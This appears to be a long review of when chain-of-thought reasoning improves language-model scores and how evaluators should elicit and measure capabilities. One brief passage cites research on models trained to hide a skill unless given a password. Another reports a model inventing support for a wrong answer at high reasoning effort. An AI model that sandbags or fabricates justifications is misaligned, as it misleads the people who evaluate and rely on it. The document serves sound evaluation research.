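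Alibaba's Qwen3 models can answer with or without a long chain of thought. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba first trained the model on worked solutions to technical problems that an earlier model could not solve without a chain of thought. After reinforcement learning on 3,995 checkable problems, it trained the model on replies both with and without reasoning, so that users could turn reasoning off. Both companies concentrated on problems where written steps are useful, which is a reason to expect larger gains on those problems than on questions of fact.

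### What a model writes with reasoning off

Switching reasoning off usually means giving the model an empty reasoning section. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) instead fills that section with one sentence saying that the thinking is finished. In both cases, the model can still work through the problem in its reply.

Qwen3 models often reason in their replies even when their reasoning mode is off. In *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025), another model judged the replies Qwen3 gave to hard mathematics and science questions with the mode off, and found reasoning in 92 to 100 percent of them. On the AIME problems, Qwen3-8B's replies averaged 4,062 tokens, more than twice the length of those from an older Qwen model with no reasoning mode.

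An on/off comparison may therefore leave out part of the CoT gain. Let D be a model's accuracy with direct answering, S its accuracy with a short chain in the reply, and L its accuracy with a long chain. Then

L − D = (S − D) + (L − S)

If the model writes a short chain with reasoning off, the comparison measures only L − S and leaves out the first part of the gain, S − D. That part was about 50 points on GSM8K for the models that Sprague and colleagues tested in 2024.

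### Mathematics and counting

The second part can be close to zero on GSM8K. *The Coupling Tax* (2026) compares the two modes, reasoning on and reasoning off, across all 1,319 test problems with the same limit on output length. With at most 256 tokens, Qwen3-8B solved 87.5 percent with reasoning off and 18.0 percent with it on. Nearly all the reasoning chains hit the limit before they reached an answer, and the few that finished were all correct. Reasoning matched the accuracy of the other mode only when the limit reached 2,048 tokens, and it then used an average of 744 tokens per problem, compared with 153 with reasoning off. A bare number takes only a few tokens, so the model must usually have written out its steps even with reasoning off.

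A long chain of thought helps more when the model is weaker or the problem is harder. *The Zero-Step Thinking* (2025) reports results for a smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. Reasoning raised the model's GSM8K score from 72.7 to 85.7 percent, but increased the tokens used per problem from 261 to 2,455. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, reasoning raised its score from 68.6 to 83.8 percent.

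*Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (Ma and Hewitt, 2026) compared mathematics with recall in the same models. The recall questions came from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and Natural Questions, a set of questions that people typed into Google. The models had no documents to consult. Each cell gives accuracy in percent, first with reasoning off and then with it on.

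| Model | MATH | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 25.9 → 80.9 | 45.2 → 60.1 | 24.6 → 30.7 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 71.6 → 85.8 | 41.4 → 55.1 | 23.1 → 28.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 65.5 → 64.9 | 11.8 → 12.7 | 6.8 → 7.4 |

The MATH gains range from 55 points to slightly below zero, probably because turning reasoning "off" meant different things for different models. The smallest model could hardly have solved 65.5 percent of competition problems without writing any steps, so it must have written out steps in its replies. GPT-OSS-20B's 25.9 percent looks much more like direct answering. If so, its 55-point gain is close to the full gain from chain-of-thought, and several times as large as its gains on recall.

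Reasoning also produces very large gains on tasks that involve keeping track of many items. In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026), models had to count how many records in a long text belonged to a category. Reasoning raised a Qwen model's accuracy from 32.3 to 96.0 percent and a Gemma model's from 30.3 to 61.7.

### Recalling a single fact

The gains on TriviaQA are surprising because most trivia questions have no steps to write out. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) studied this effect in Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B. They used two sets of 1,000 short factual questions, SimpleQA-Verified and EntityQuestions, and had each model answer every question up to 100 times. They then estimated the chance of getting at least one correct answer in k attempts. Reasoning raised this chance for every model on both sets, often by more when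 k was large. With reasoning, the models therefore gave some correct answers that they almost never reached by answering directly, even after many attempts.

The researchers then tested how much the content of the reasoning matters by replacing Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think", repeated to the same length. Single-attempt accuracy rose from 20.6 percent with reasoning off to 26.2 percent on SimpleQA-Verified, and from 45.7 to 55.4 percent on EntityQuestions. Writing the sentence only once helped less, so the extra tokens mattered as well as turning reasoning on. Ordinary reasoning scores 27.9 and 56.9 percent elsewhere in the paper, so meaningless text seems to give most of the benefit on a single attempt.

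Gekhman and colleagues nevertheless attribute most of the gain, measured over many attempts, to related facts that the model recalls along the way. They extracted these facts from the reasoning, deleted statements that gave away the answer, and put the rest in the prompt with reasoning off. The facts helped much more than filler of the same length. In one case the question was who the tenth king of Nepal was. Gemini answered wrongly at first, but it got the right name once it had a list of the other kings. (This example isn't a pure case of association, since listing kings in order is also a way of counting to the tenth.)

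Recalling facts while reasoning can also mislead a model. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4 percent of final answers were correct when every checkable fact in the reasoning was correct, compared with 26.4 percent when at least one was false. On EntityQuestions the figures were 71.1 and 32.2 percent. Hard questions probably cause both false facts and wrong answers, and the difference was much smaller when Gekhman and colleagues compared answers to the same question. The chain about the populations of Texas and California fails in the same way.

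A model can only recall what it has stored, so *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tried to separate storage from recall. The study tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A fact counted as stored if the model could usually supply it when given the preceding part of the article. It counted as known only if the model could usually answer four questions about it, two in each direction, such as where Oasis played their first gig and which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

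The strongest models had stored 95 to 98 percent of the facts. They failed to recall 26 to 34 percent of them with reasoning off, but only 11 or 12 percent with reasoning on. With reasoning, models trained to reason recalled 40 to 65 percent of the facts they had stored but could not recall without it, and at most 20 percent of those they did not seem to have stored. Reasoning helped most with rare facts and with questions that reversed the order in which the article gave the information.

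These results seem to conflict with the small gains that Sprague and colleagues found on knowledge tests in 2024. One reason may be that those tests were mostly multiple-choice. Calderon and colleagues found that models had more trouble producing the answer to a reversed question than to a direct one, but could pick either answer from a list about as easily. If the options help a model recall a fact, reasoning adds less. The Aristotle question also needs only rough dates, which may be easier to recall than an exact name or year.

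Training may also have left models reasoning in ways that are poorly suited to recall. Ma and Hewitt gave GPT-OSS-20B further reinforcement learning on trivia questions, and its TriviaQA accuracy with reasoning rose from 60.1 to 70.0 percent, while its average chain grew only from 94 to 107 tokens. On many of the questions it newly got right, it wrote the correct answer earlier in the chain.

### Chains of facts

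Reasoning generally helps more when a question combines several facts. In the Chinese benchmark by You and colleagues, the questions state their steps, and this pattern holds for all four Qwen3 models tested with reasoning both off and on. The table gives their accuracy in percent in each mode.

| Qwen3 model | One hop | Three hops | Six hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14B | 46.2 → 45.4 | 41.4 → 46.9 | 21.9 → 40.4 |
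| 32B | 46.8 → 52.1 | 43.2 → 49.6 | 27.2 → 41.7 |
| 30B-A3B | 44.2 → 50.6 | 21.1 → 49.3 | 17.9 → 41.9 |
| 235B-A22B | 61.7 → 64.2 | 51.2 → 62.9 | 41.3 → 51.7 |
| Average gain | +3.3 | +13.0 | +16.9 |

You et al. also asked each hop of the six-hop questions separately, supplying the correct answer to the previous hop. Reasoning then added only 5.6 points on average. Better recall of single facts can compound over six hops, but the larger gain on whole questions suggests that reasoning also helps models connect the facts.

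In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) tested six models on SimpleQA, which asks for single facts, and FRAMES, whose questions need several facts. One FRAMES question asks who would have been Prime Minister when Princess Diana was ten if she had been born three years earlier. The solver must recall her year of birth (1961), calculate that she would have turned ten in 1968, and recall that Harold Wilson was in office then. The table gives accuracy in percent with reasoning off and on. For the two GPT-5 models, "off" is the lowest effort setting, which produced no reasoning tokens.

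| Model | SimpleQA | FRAMES |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1 → 41.4 | 14.6 → 64.9 |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.0 → 22.1 | 22.0 → 47.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6 → 22.4 | 16.9 → 32.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0 → 25.9 | 50.4 → 52.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.8 → 3.3 | 8.3 → 17.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 4.0 → 3.4 | 8.6 → 18.3 |
| Average gain | +6.7 | +18.7 |

GPT-5 gained 50 points on FRAMES with reasoning on, partly because it declined fewer questions. It was prompted to say "I don't know" when unsure, and with reasoning off it did so on 75 percent of the questions. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 58 percent to 81 percent with reasoning on. Some of its refusals may have been justified, so the 50 points could still be a fair measure of what reasoning adds. The other models gained an average of 12.4 points on FRAMES and 3.7 on SimpleQA.

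Claude Sonnet 4 gained little from reasoning on either test. The instructions required the answer to be on its own line but allowed steps before it, so Claude may have written a short chain of thought even with reasoning turned off.

Gekhman and colleagues found no such advantage for complex questions. In SimpleQA-Verified, the questions labelled as multi-step or as requiring reasoning gained about as much as the rest. But 903 of the 1,000 questions need only one hop, so the complex group was small and its result uncertain. The results on FRAMES and the Chinese benchmark are stronger evidence.

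These results all come from questions whose wording largely states the steps needed to answer them. The Diana question, for example, specifies its operations, some of which are arithmetic. The results therefore can't show whether a long chain helps a model work out steps that the question doesn't state, as it must on StrategyQA.

### More effort, and the old instruction

Many services let users choose how much a model reasons, but on factual questions most of the benefit comes from having the model reason at all, rather than from having it reason longer. Zhao and colleagues varied the amount of reasoning for 14 models and found that most did not improve consistently with more. On the FRAMES benchmark, GPT-5 gained 3 to 5 points between low and medium effort and nothing more at high effort, which used over twice as many tokens. OpenAI's o4-mini used more than eight times as many tokens at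 high effort as at low, with almost no change in accuracy.

Longer reasoning can also lead a model to answer wrongly when it would otherwise have declined. Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-OSS-20B when the computer scientist John Mylopoulos became a fellow of an AI society. At low effort, it wrote that it didn't know. At high effort, it proposed 2005, made up support for that date, and gave it as the answer. The correct year is 1993. Across SimpleQA, the share of questions the model got wrong rose by 25 percentage points at higher effort, and 95 percent of the new errors were on questions it had declined at lower effort.

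Time and token limits complicate comparisons of reasoning effort on harder tasks. In a spatial test from *Holistic Evaluation of Multimodal LLMs on Spatial Intelligence* (2025), GPT-5 scored 48.3 percent at minimal effort. At high effort, it exceeded a 15-minute limit or a token limit on 28 questions. It scored 52.5 percent with these marked wrong and 68.9 percent with them left out. Its true score at high effort probably lies between the two, since the unfinished questions tended to be harder.

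Telling a reasoning model to "think step by step" asks for something it already does. OpenAI's guide to o1 advised users to leave such instructions out, as Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) note in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*. Ma and Hewitt tested the instruction on their three models and GPT-5.2, with reasoning always turned on. It raised accuracy on the two recall tests by 0.8 points on average, and four of the eight increases were statistically significant. On MATH, three models lost between 0.5 and 1.0 points.

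Ma and Hewitt conclude that the instruction helps with recall but not with mathematics, where training has already taught the models to reason well. However, it helped GPT-5.2, the strongest model, about equally with both, adding 1.2 points on MATH, 1.1 on Natural Questions and 0.7 on TriviaQA. All these effects are far smaller than the gains from the same kind of instruction in 2022.

### Tests with no room left

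In the experiments for *The Coupling Tax*, Qwen3.5-27B solved 95.5 percent of GSM8K with reasoning off and a limit of 512 tokens. It missed about 59 problems, so no method could add more than 4.5 points. This fits a definition of saturation cited in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026), in which the best models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores have reached a practical ceiling.

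Some GSM8K questions are faulty, so even perfect reasoning would score below 100 percent. Vendrow and colleagues examined 300 of the problems, removed 26 as badly written and corrected the official answer to one more. One of the removed problems gives a farmer ten stalls in one sentence and twenty in the next. About 9 percent of the sample was faulty, but the best models get only about 5 percent wrong, so they must match the official answer on some faulty problems. On others, better reasoning could lower the score. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) describes a GSM8K problem that can be read in two ways. The official answer follows the less natural reading, but 107 of 134 models, including every leading reasoning model, chose the more natural one.

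When a model already answers most questions correctly, a small gain in accuracy can remove a large share of its errors. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports that reasoning raised GPT-5's accuracy by 3.4 points on 1,037 practice questions for the American law school admission test, which removed about half of its errors. On another set of 77 questions, the gain was 5.2 points, but that was only four more correct answers and could have been chance. Claude Opus 4 gained 3.9 points on the logic questions and 0.2 on reading comprehension, where the passage supplies the facts.

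When a model already scores near the maximum, a lack of improvement from reasoning is harder to interpret. In *SyntaxBench* (2026), a test of operations on the letters in a text, Gemma 4 31B scored almost the same with reasoning on and off on four tasks it had nearly mastered. The researchers suggest that reasoning added nothing useful to these tasks. It is equally possible that reasoning would have helped on harder versions, which the test did not include.

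Current scores on StrategyQA are scarce. Ma and Hewitt report 71.5 percent for GPT-OSS-20B with reasoning on, and 74.5 percent after further training on trivia. Both are below the 85.5 percent that GPT-4o scored with direct answers in 2024. Exact-match scoring may have lowered both of the GPT-OSS-20B scores. On TriviaQA, it gave the model 36.5 percent, while a more lenient rule gave 60.1 percent. Part of the 3-point improvement on StrategyQA could also come from answers that fit the exact-match rule better. Few of StrategyQA's official answers are in dispute, so a model at 71.5 percent could still improve by more than 20 points. Ma and Hewitt did not test the model on StrategyQA with reasoning off, so their results don't show how much of its score came from reasoning.

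## What do such results show about what a model can do?

A test score depends on the prompt, exemplars, settings and scoring rule as well as the model. A good score shows that the model can do the task under those conditions, while a bad one may only mean that the evaluator chose the wrong conditions. Evaluators call the search for the right conditions elicitation. A CoT gain near zero is weak evidence about a model's limits, especially if the test used only a few hundred questions of one kind.

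### Why a score is a lower bound

Wei and colleagues concluded from their results that direct prompting "only provides a lower bound on the capabilities of large language models". To see why, let a(p) be a model's accuracy with prompt p, and let A be its accuracy with the best fair prompt. A fair prompt can contain instructions and worked examples, but no information about the answers to the test questions. Then

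a(p) ≤ A for every fair prompt p

Apart from sampling error, a model's score with any one prompt is a lower bound on the accuracy it could reach with the best possible prompt. PaLM 540B scored 17.9 percent on GSM8K when it answered directly, and chain-of-thought prompting raised that bound to 56.9 percent. Neither score sets an upper limit, because nobody has tried every prompt.

A single failure therefore doesn't prove that a model lacks an ability, though a single success can prove that it has one. Wei and colleagues cite an extreme case from earlier research, in which GPT-3's accuracy on a sentiment test ranged from 54.3 to 93.4 percent depending only on the order of the exemplars. Someone who tried only the worst order might have concluded that GPT-3 could hardly tell positive sentiment from negative.

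A correct answer shows only that the model can do what the test requires. Wei and colleagues read 50 of LaMDA's correct chains of thought on GSM8K and found sound reasoning in all but two, which had reached the right number by coincidence. When Kawabata and Sugawara had GPT-4 judge Llama 2 7B's correct answers on StrategyQA, only 19 percent had valid reasoning behind them. A right answer on GSM8K is therefore much better evidence of reasoning than a right "yes" or "no" on StrategyQA. Even among 50 of LaMDA's wrong answers on GSM8K, 46 percent came from chains that were almost correct, with a slip such as a calculation error or a missing step.

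The CoT gain is the difference between two lower bounds on what the model can do, so it isn't itself a bound. A poor direct prompt makes the gain too large, and a poor chain-of-thought prompt makes it too small. GPT-3's zero-shot gain on StrategyQA was 42 points with one answer phrase and −2 with another.

### Picking the best prompt

Trying many prompts is a good way to raise the bound. But if the evaluator tries them all on the test questions and reports the best score, that score will usually be too high. Suppose that 20 prompts are equally good, and that any two of them give different outcomes (one right, one wrong) on a share d of the N questions. The best of the 20 will beat their true accuracy by an average of about

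1.87 × √(d / 2N)

where 1.87 is the average maximum of 20 draws from a standard normal distribution. If d is 20 percent, the best prompt looks 5.9 points too good on 100 questions, 2.7 points on StrategyQA's 490 test questions and 1.6 points on GSM8K's 1,319.

Putting more effort into one method's prompts than the other's distorts the gain in the same way. If an evaluator tries five chain-of-thought prompts and one direct prompt, all equally good, the best of the five will show a false gain of about 1.7 points on the StrategyQA test set. Sprague and colleagues took the best score for each method from each paper, so the published comparisons they collected may contain some of this bias.

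The usual remedy is to choose the prompt on one set of questions and report its score on another. International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from a group of governments that includes the UK, the US and the EU, recommends three separate sets:

- an exploratory set of two to five questions, for trying things out by hand;
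- a tuning set with 70 to 80 percent of the questions, for choosing the prompt and settings;
- an evaluation set with the remaining 20 to 30 percent, for the final score.

The guide lists tuning on the final questions among the most common and serious mistakes in elicitation. A score on questions not used for tuning avoids this selection effect, but is still a lower bound on A.

These percentages leave too few evaluation questions when the test is small. StrategyQA has 2,780 questions in all, so the evaluation set would have at most 834, too few to detect a 3-point gain reliably. The guide calls the percentages a rule of thumb and adds that the absolute size of the tuning set is what usually matters. A few hundred tuning questions are probably enough to choose between a handful of prompts.

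### When a gain of zero looks like a ceiling

If chain of thought does not improve a model's score on a task, an evaluator should not conclude that elicitation is complete and that the score shows the model's full ability. In 2024, chain of thought lowered GPT-4o's score on StrategyQA by one point but raised it by 17 points on murder mysteries and 37 on GSM8K. An evaluator could not have predicted those gains from the StrategyQA result.

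A zero gain from chain of thought also doesn't show that a model has reached its limit on a test. GPT-3 scored about the same on StrategyQA with and without written steps, yet exemplars raised both scores by about 12 points. On MuSR's problems about assigning people to tasks, chain of thought lowered most models' scores until the prompt contained one exemplar. Without any written steps, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 20 points higher on sums of two recalled facts when the prompt repeated the question. Search is another option for implicit multi-hop questions. With search and a broader question to guide it, PaLM-2L gained 9.3 points on StrategyQA, about twice the average gain from chain of thought in the 14 newer models.

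Elicitation is more plausibly complete if several unrelated methods fail to raise the score on new questions and a second team can't raise it either. Even then, the conclusion is provisional. *The Elicitation Game*, which compares elicitation methods on models trained to reveal a skill only when given a password, points out that people have sometimes found new abilities in models long after their release.

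### Without steps, with steps and with tools

The best possible score A depends on what the model may do before it answers. An evaluator may want to know one of three quantities, which can differ greatly. The table gives GPT-4o mini's accuracy in percent from Sprague and colleagues' experiment with Python plans.

| What the model may do | Question that the score answers | GSM8K | GSM8K-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
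| Answer at once | How much can the network work out before it writes anything? | 32.8 | 12.3 |
| Write steps | What can the model work out by itself? | 94.2 | 52.2 |
| Write a program for Python to run | What can a user achieve with the model and a tool? | 90.5 | 70.4 |

Ability without written steps matters to users who need an instant answer and to researchers who want to know how much reasoning a model can do without writing it down. It is a poor guide to ordinary use, because current chat models usually write out their working, so ability with steps is the better measure when a person asks a question and reads the reply. Ability with tools is the best measure of what people could do with a model, good or bad, since they can connect it to a search engine or an interpreter.

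On GSM8K, GPT-4o mini did slightly worse with Python than with chain of thought. But the Python prompt used different exemplars and required the model to write a program even when reasoning in text would have been better. An evaluator measuring ability with tools should make the tool available but optional.

People can easily confuse these quantities when both are called a "time horizon". METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reports time horizons in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* for AI agents (models set up to act in many steps with tools) on more than a hundred software tasks. GPT-6 Astra's time horizon of roughly 15 to 40 minutes is for answers without written reasoning. The two measure different abilities on different tasks, so we would learn little about progress by comparing them.

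### Designing a comparison

Suppose an evaluator wants to detect a gain from chain of thought as small as 3 points on implicit multi-hop questions, compare it with the gain on arithmetic, and see whether exemplars change the results. Testing both kinds of question with and without chain of thought, using 0, 1, 4 or 8 exemplars, requires 16 conditions and gives eight gains to measure.

The two sets of questions should differ as little as possible except in what the evaluator wants to study. Both can ask for a short free-form answer, because lucky guesses on yes/no questions roughly halve any measured gain. A pilot run can help match the difficulty, so that the model's direct scores are similar on both sets and leave room to improve. The questions should be new, since GSM8K and StrategyQA have been public since 2021.

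The number of questions depends on how often the outcome changes between the two methods. If F is again the number of answers that chain of thought corrects and B the number that it spoils, the share that changes is d = (F + B) / N and the gain is g = (F − B) / N. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the gain at the usual threshold of 0.05, the evaluator needs about

N ≈ 7.85 × d / g²

The constant is (1.960 + 0.842)², where 1.960 comes from the threshold and 0.842 from the 80 percent chance.

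Based on earlier results, 20 percent is a reasonable guess for d, and the pilot can check it. When Cheng and colleagues added eight exemplars to Llama 3.1 8B's prompt, the outcome changed on 14 percent of GSM8K problems. The search method changed PaLM-2L's outcome on 21.5 percent of StrategyQA questions.

The design tests eight gains, so the evaluator should limit false positives by dividing the significance threshold by eight, to 0.00625. This raises the constant in the formula to 12.79. The table shows how many questions the evaluator needs to detect a 3-point gain.

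| Share of outcomes that change | One comparison | Eight comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 870 | 1,420 |
| 20% | 1,740 | 2,840 |
| 30% | 2,620 | 4,260 |

With 490 questions, the size of StrategyQA's test set, an evaluator would detect a real 3-point gain only about a third of the time, even with a single comparison. Finding no significant difference is therefore weak evidence that there is no gain. Detecting the gain on arithmetic takes far fewer questions because the gain is much larger. If chain of thought adds 30 points and switches half of the answers between right and wrong, fewer than 100 questions are enough.

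Testing whether the gain changes with the number of exemplars takes more data because it means comparing two gains, each with its own random error. If those errors are independent, detecting a 3-point change in the gain between zero and eight exemplars takes about 3,490 questions.

The choice of exemplars also introduces chance variation. For each number of exemplars above zero, the evaluator could draw five random sets and use each set for both methods, including the working for chain of thought and removing it for direct answering. If the gain from chain of thought varies by s points (one standard deviation) between sets, the average over five sets has a standard error of s / √5. In the experiments by Chung and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on geometry varied by 6.4 points between orders of 64 exemplars. If its gain varied as much, the standard error would be 2.9 points, and the evaluator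 could not detect a 3-point gain however many test questions they used. Qwen3-14B's accuracy on number theory varied by less than one point, so five sets would be plenty.

With 2,850 multi-hop questions, 1,000 arithmetic questions and five exemplar sets, the design requires 123,200 answers. That is feasible for short questions, but it helps explain why few studies vary every factor at once.

### Checking the outputs

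With a target of 3 points, small scoring problems matter. If the program marks unreadable answers wrong, and the unreadable shares are u_cot and u_direct, the true gain could be anywhere between

g − u_direct and g + u_cot

On StrategyQA, chain-of-thought prompting raised Gemma 2 9B's measured accuracy by 7.3 points, but the scoring program could not read 11.7 percent of the direct answers and 0.3 percent of the chain-of-thought answers. If it marked all of these wrong, the true gain was between −4.4 and 7.6 points. Evaluators should therefore keep such answers well below 1 percent in every condition and read any that remain themselves.

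A program can also extract the wrong answer without reporting a problem, as the GSM8K scoring software did when it took the last number instead of the boxed one. Reading a random sample of outputs from each condition can reveal such errors. If 200 outputs contain none, the true error rate is probably below 1.5 percent.

The direct answers must contain no working. The evaluator can check how early the answer appears and also limit the reply to a few tokens. For a reasoning model, the service's count of reasoning tokens should also be zero. If a share v of the direct answers contains a full chain of thought, the measured gain from chain-of-thought prompting is roughly (1 − v) times the real one. With v at 20 percent, a gain of 50 points would be measured as about 40.

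### A baseline with equal computation

An evaluator can give direct answering as much computation as chain of thought by combining several direct answers, as Sprague and colleagues suggest. The number needed depends on which tokens the evaluator counts. Suppose a question has 60 tokens, a direct answer 5 and a chain of thought 150. Processing a prompt token takes about as much computation as generating a token, so a direct answer uses 65 tokens in total and a chain uses 210, and about three direct answers match one chain. If the evaluator counts only generated tokens, it takes 30 direct answers. Generated tokens matter more for the user's waiting time, because the model must produce them one after another.

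The evaluator could run the baseline with both 3 and 30 direct answers and take a majority vote of each set. The prompts should vary, or the answers should be sampled, since greedy decoding normally gives the same answer to the same prompt. A vote can remove random errors, but it can't fix a question that the model usually gets wrong.

For recent models, a useful second baseline adds filler tokens or repeats the question until the prompt is as long as the original prompt plus the chain of thought. This gives the model more computation before it answers, without any written steps. If chain of thought still does better than both baselines, the content of the steps is probably the reason.

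### Reading the result

Suppose that, with four exemplars, chain of thought corrects 328 of the 2,850 multi-hop answers and spoils 242. The gain is 86 / 2,850, or 3.0 points. A simple paired test, McNemar's test, looks only at the 570 questions whose outcome changed and asks whether the split could be chance:

z = (F − B) / √(F + B) = 86 / √570 ≈ 3.6

A value this large would occur by chance about 3 times in 10,000, well below the corrected threshold of 0.00625. The 95 percent confidence interval for the gain is 1.4 to 4.7 points. If a test of 490 questions had almost the same proportions, with 56 answers corrected and 42 spoiled, z would be only 1.4, which is not significant. An unpaired test, with different questions for each method, would need about 3,550 questions per method to detect a 3-point gain from a starting score of 70 percent. That is twice as many as the paired test needs when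 20 percent of outcomes change.

Holm's method corrects for the eight comparisons slightly better than dividing 0.05 by eight throughout, because it controls false positives as strictly and can detect more real gains. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/8, the next with 0.05/7 and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

McNemar's test handles one set of exemplars at a time. The evaluator can analyse all five sets together with a generalised linear mixed model, which estimates the effects of the method and the number of exemplars while allowing each question its own difficulty and each exemplar set its own effect. NIST, the US standards institute, applied mixed models to results from 22 language models on three tests and found that this approach often measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

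Evaluators should write down the main comparisons, exclusion rules and thresholds before seeing any results. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends this practice, called preregistration, along with calculating how many questions the test needs. It also advises keeping full logs and running each question more than once, because a model's outputs can vary even when its settings are meant to remove randomness.

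### What evaluators do

Elicitation became part of safety testing partly because it can change a model's ability with very little computation. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) compared methods by how much more training computation would have produced the same improvement. If a model trained with computation C reaches a certain score with the method, and would need C′ to reach it without the method, the compute-equivalent gain is C′ / C.

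Chain of thought had an estimated compute-equivalent gain of more than 9 on many tests. Few-shot prompting had a gain of more than 26 on SuperGLUE, a set of language tests, though less on others. Most of the methods studied had a gain above 5. Many of the estimates are minimums, based on finding a larger model that does worse without the method than a smaller one does with it. PaLM's GSM8K results have this pattern. The 62-billion-parameter model gained 20 points from chain of thought, so it must have scored at least 20 percent with it, while the 540-billion-parameter model scored 17.9 percent answering directly.

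Davidson and colleagues relied on published results, have limited confidence in any single estimate, and warn that many methods help only in particular areas. An evaluator therefore can't use a compute-equivalent gain measured on arithmetic to determine how much chain of thought adds on implicit multi-hop questions. Because people may find better methods after a model's release, Davidson and colleagues suggest a "safety buffer", in which developers introduce protective measures before the model reaches a dangerous level in tests.

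Current guidance treats chain of thought as a minimum. METR (2024) recommends that a model under test should at least be able to reason in writing, use a command line and manage long tasks. The evaluator improves the set-up on practice tasks, then runs the final test and sorts the remaining failures into three groups:

- Spurious failures, such as refusing a task or using the wrong answer format, have an easy fix that works for nearly all tasks. The evaluator corrects them even in the final test.
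- Real failures, such as lacking expert knowledge or struggling with unavoidable mental arithmetic, have no obvious fix. The evaluator tries to reduce them on the practice tasks but counts any that remain.
- Trade-offs, such as doing arithmetic mentally when code would work better, have a fix that may cause trouble on other tasks. The evaluator can correct them in the final test, or try to fix them on the practice tasks and count the rest.

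Whether a failure counts as spurious or real depends on what the evaluator has already tried. LaMDA scored no better than chance on coin flips when it answered directly, which might have looked like a real failure, but exemplars with written steps raised its score to 99.6 percent. METR had not confirmed this division by experiment when it published the guidelines, and described its recommendations as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only". METR's *autonomy evals guide* warns that misclassified failures can bias the result in either direction. Treating a real failure as spurious overstates the model's ability, and the reverse mistake understates it.

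At the end, METR's evaluators declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. Since they could have missed one, METR suggests having another team try later. If the model scores much higher on the practice tasks than on the final test, METR takes this as a warning that the set-up fits the practice tasks too closely.

*A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, takes a similar approach. Its checklist requires a suitable baseline, a pilot study and protection against test data leaking into tuning. Under the protocol, researchers should try every prompting technique that might help, including chain of thought, and report the ones that don't. Reporting failed attempts lets readers judge how thorough the search was.

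According to the International Network's guide, a comparison of models should score every output by the same rule, but whether every model should get the same prompt depends on the purpose. An identical prompt tests how models respond to that prompt, whereas a prompt tuned to each model gives a better estimate of what each can do. The guide covers how to run tests, not how to interpret the results. It builds on a NIST draft, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*. NIST announced the draft in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which invited public comments until 31 March 2026.

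### What the EU code requires

In the EU, elicitation is part of how developers can comply with the law. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) covers general-purpose models that could pose risks to society as a whole. Companies that sign it agree to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation in their safety evaluations, and to minimise the risk of underestimating a model. They must at least match two things:

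- the elicitation skills of the people who might misuse the model;
- the tools and other support that the model is likely to have in ordinary use.

The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* lists prompt engineering, tools, fine-tuning and changes to the amount of computation as examples. It doesn't name chain-of-thought prompting, but a score from direct answers alone would be hard to defend under either requirement, because most users and potential misusers can get a model to write out its steps. The code also mentions adequate samples, statistical power and repeated tests with different prompts as ways to show that an evaluation is sound.

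The code is voluntary. As artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains, developers can show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and the European Commission has had the power to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026.

Developers have described their elicitation in different ways, which makes their scores harder to compare. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares the published practices of eight companies with the code's requirements. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, it lists flexible token limits in cybersecurity tests and "pass@5" results in some tests on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Pass@5 counts a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds. A model with a 20 percent chance of solving a task on each independent attempt has a pass@5 of about 67 percent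 (1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67). Pass@5 makes sense when a user can try repeatedly and recognise a success. It would be useless on a yes/no test like StrategyQA, because random guessing would score about 97 percent.
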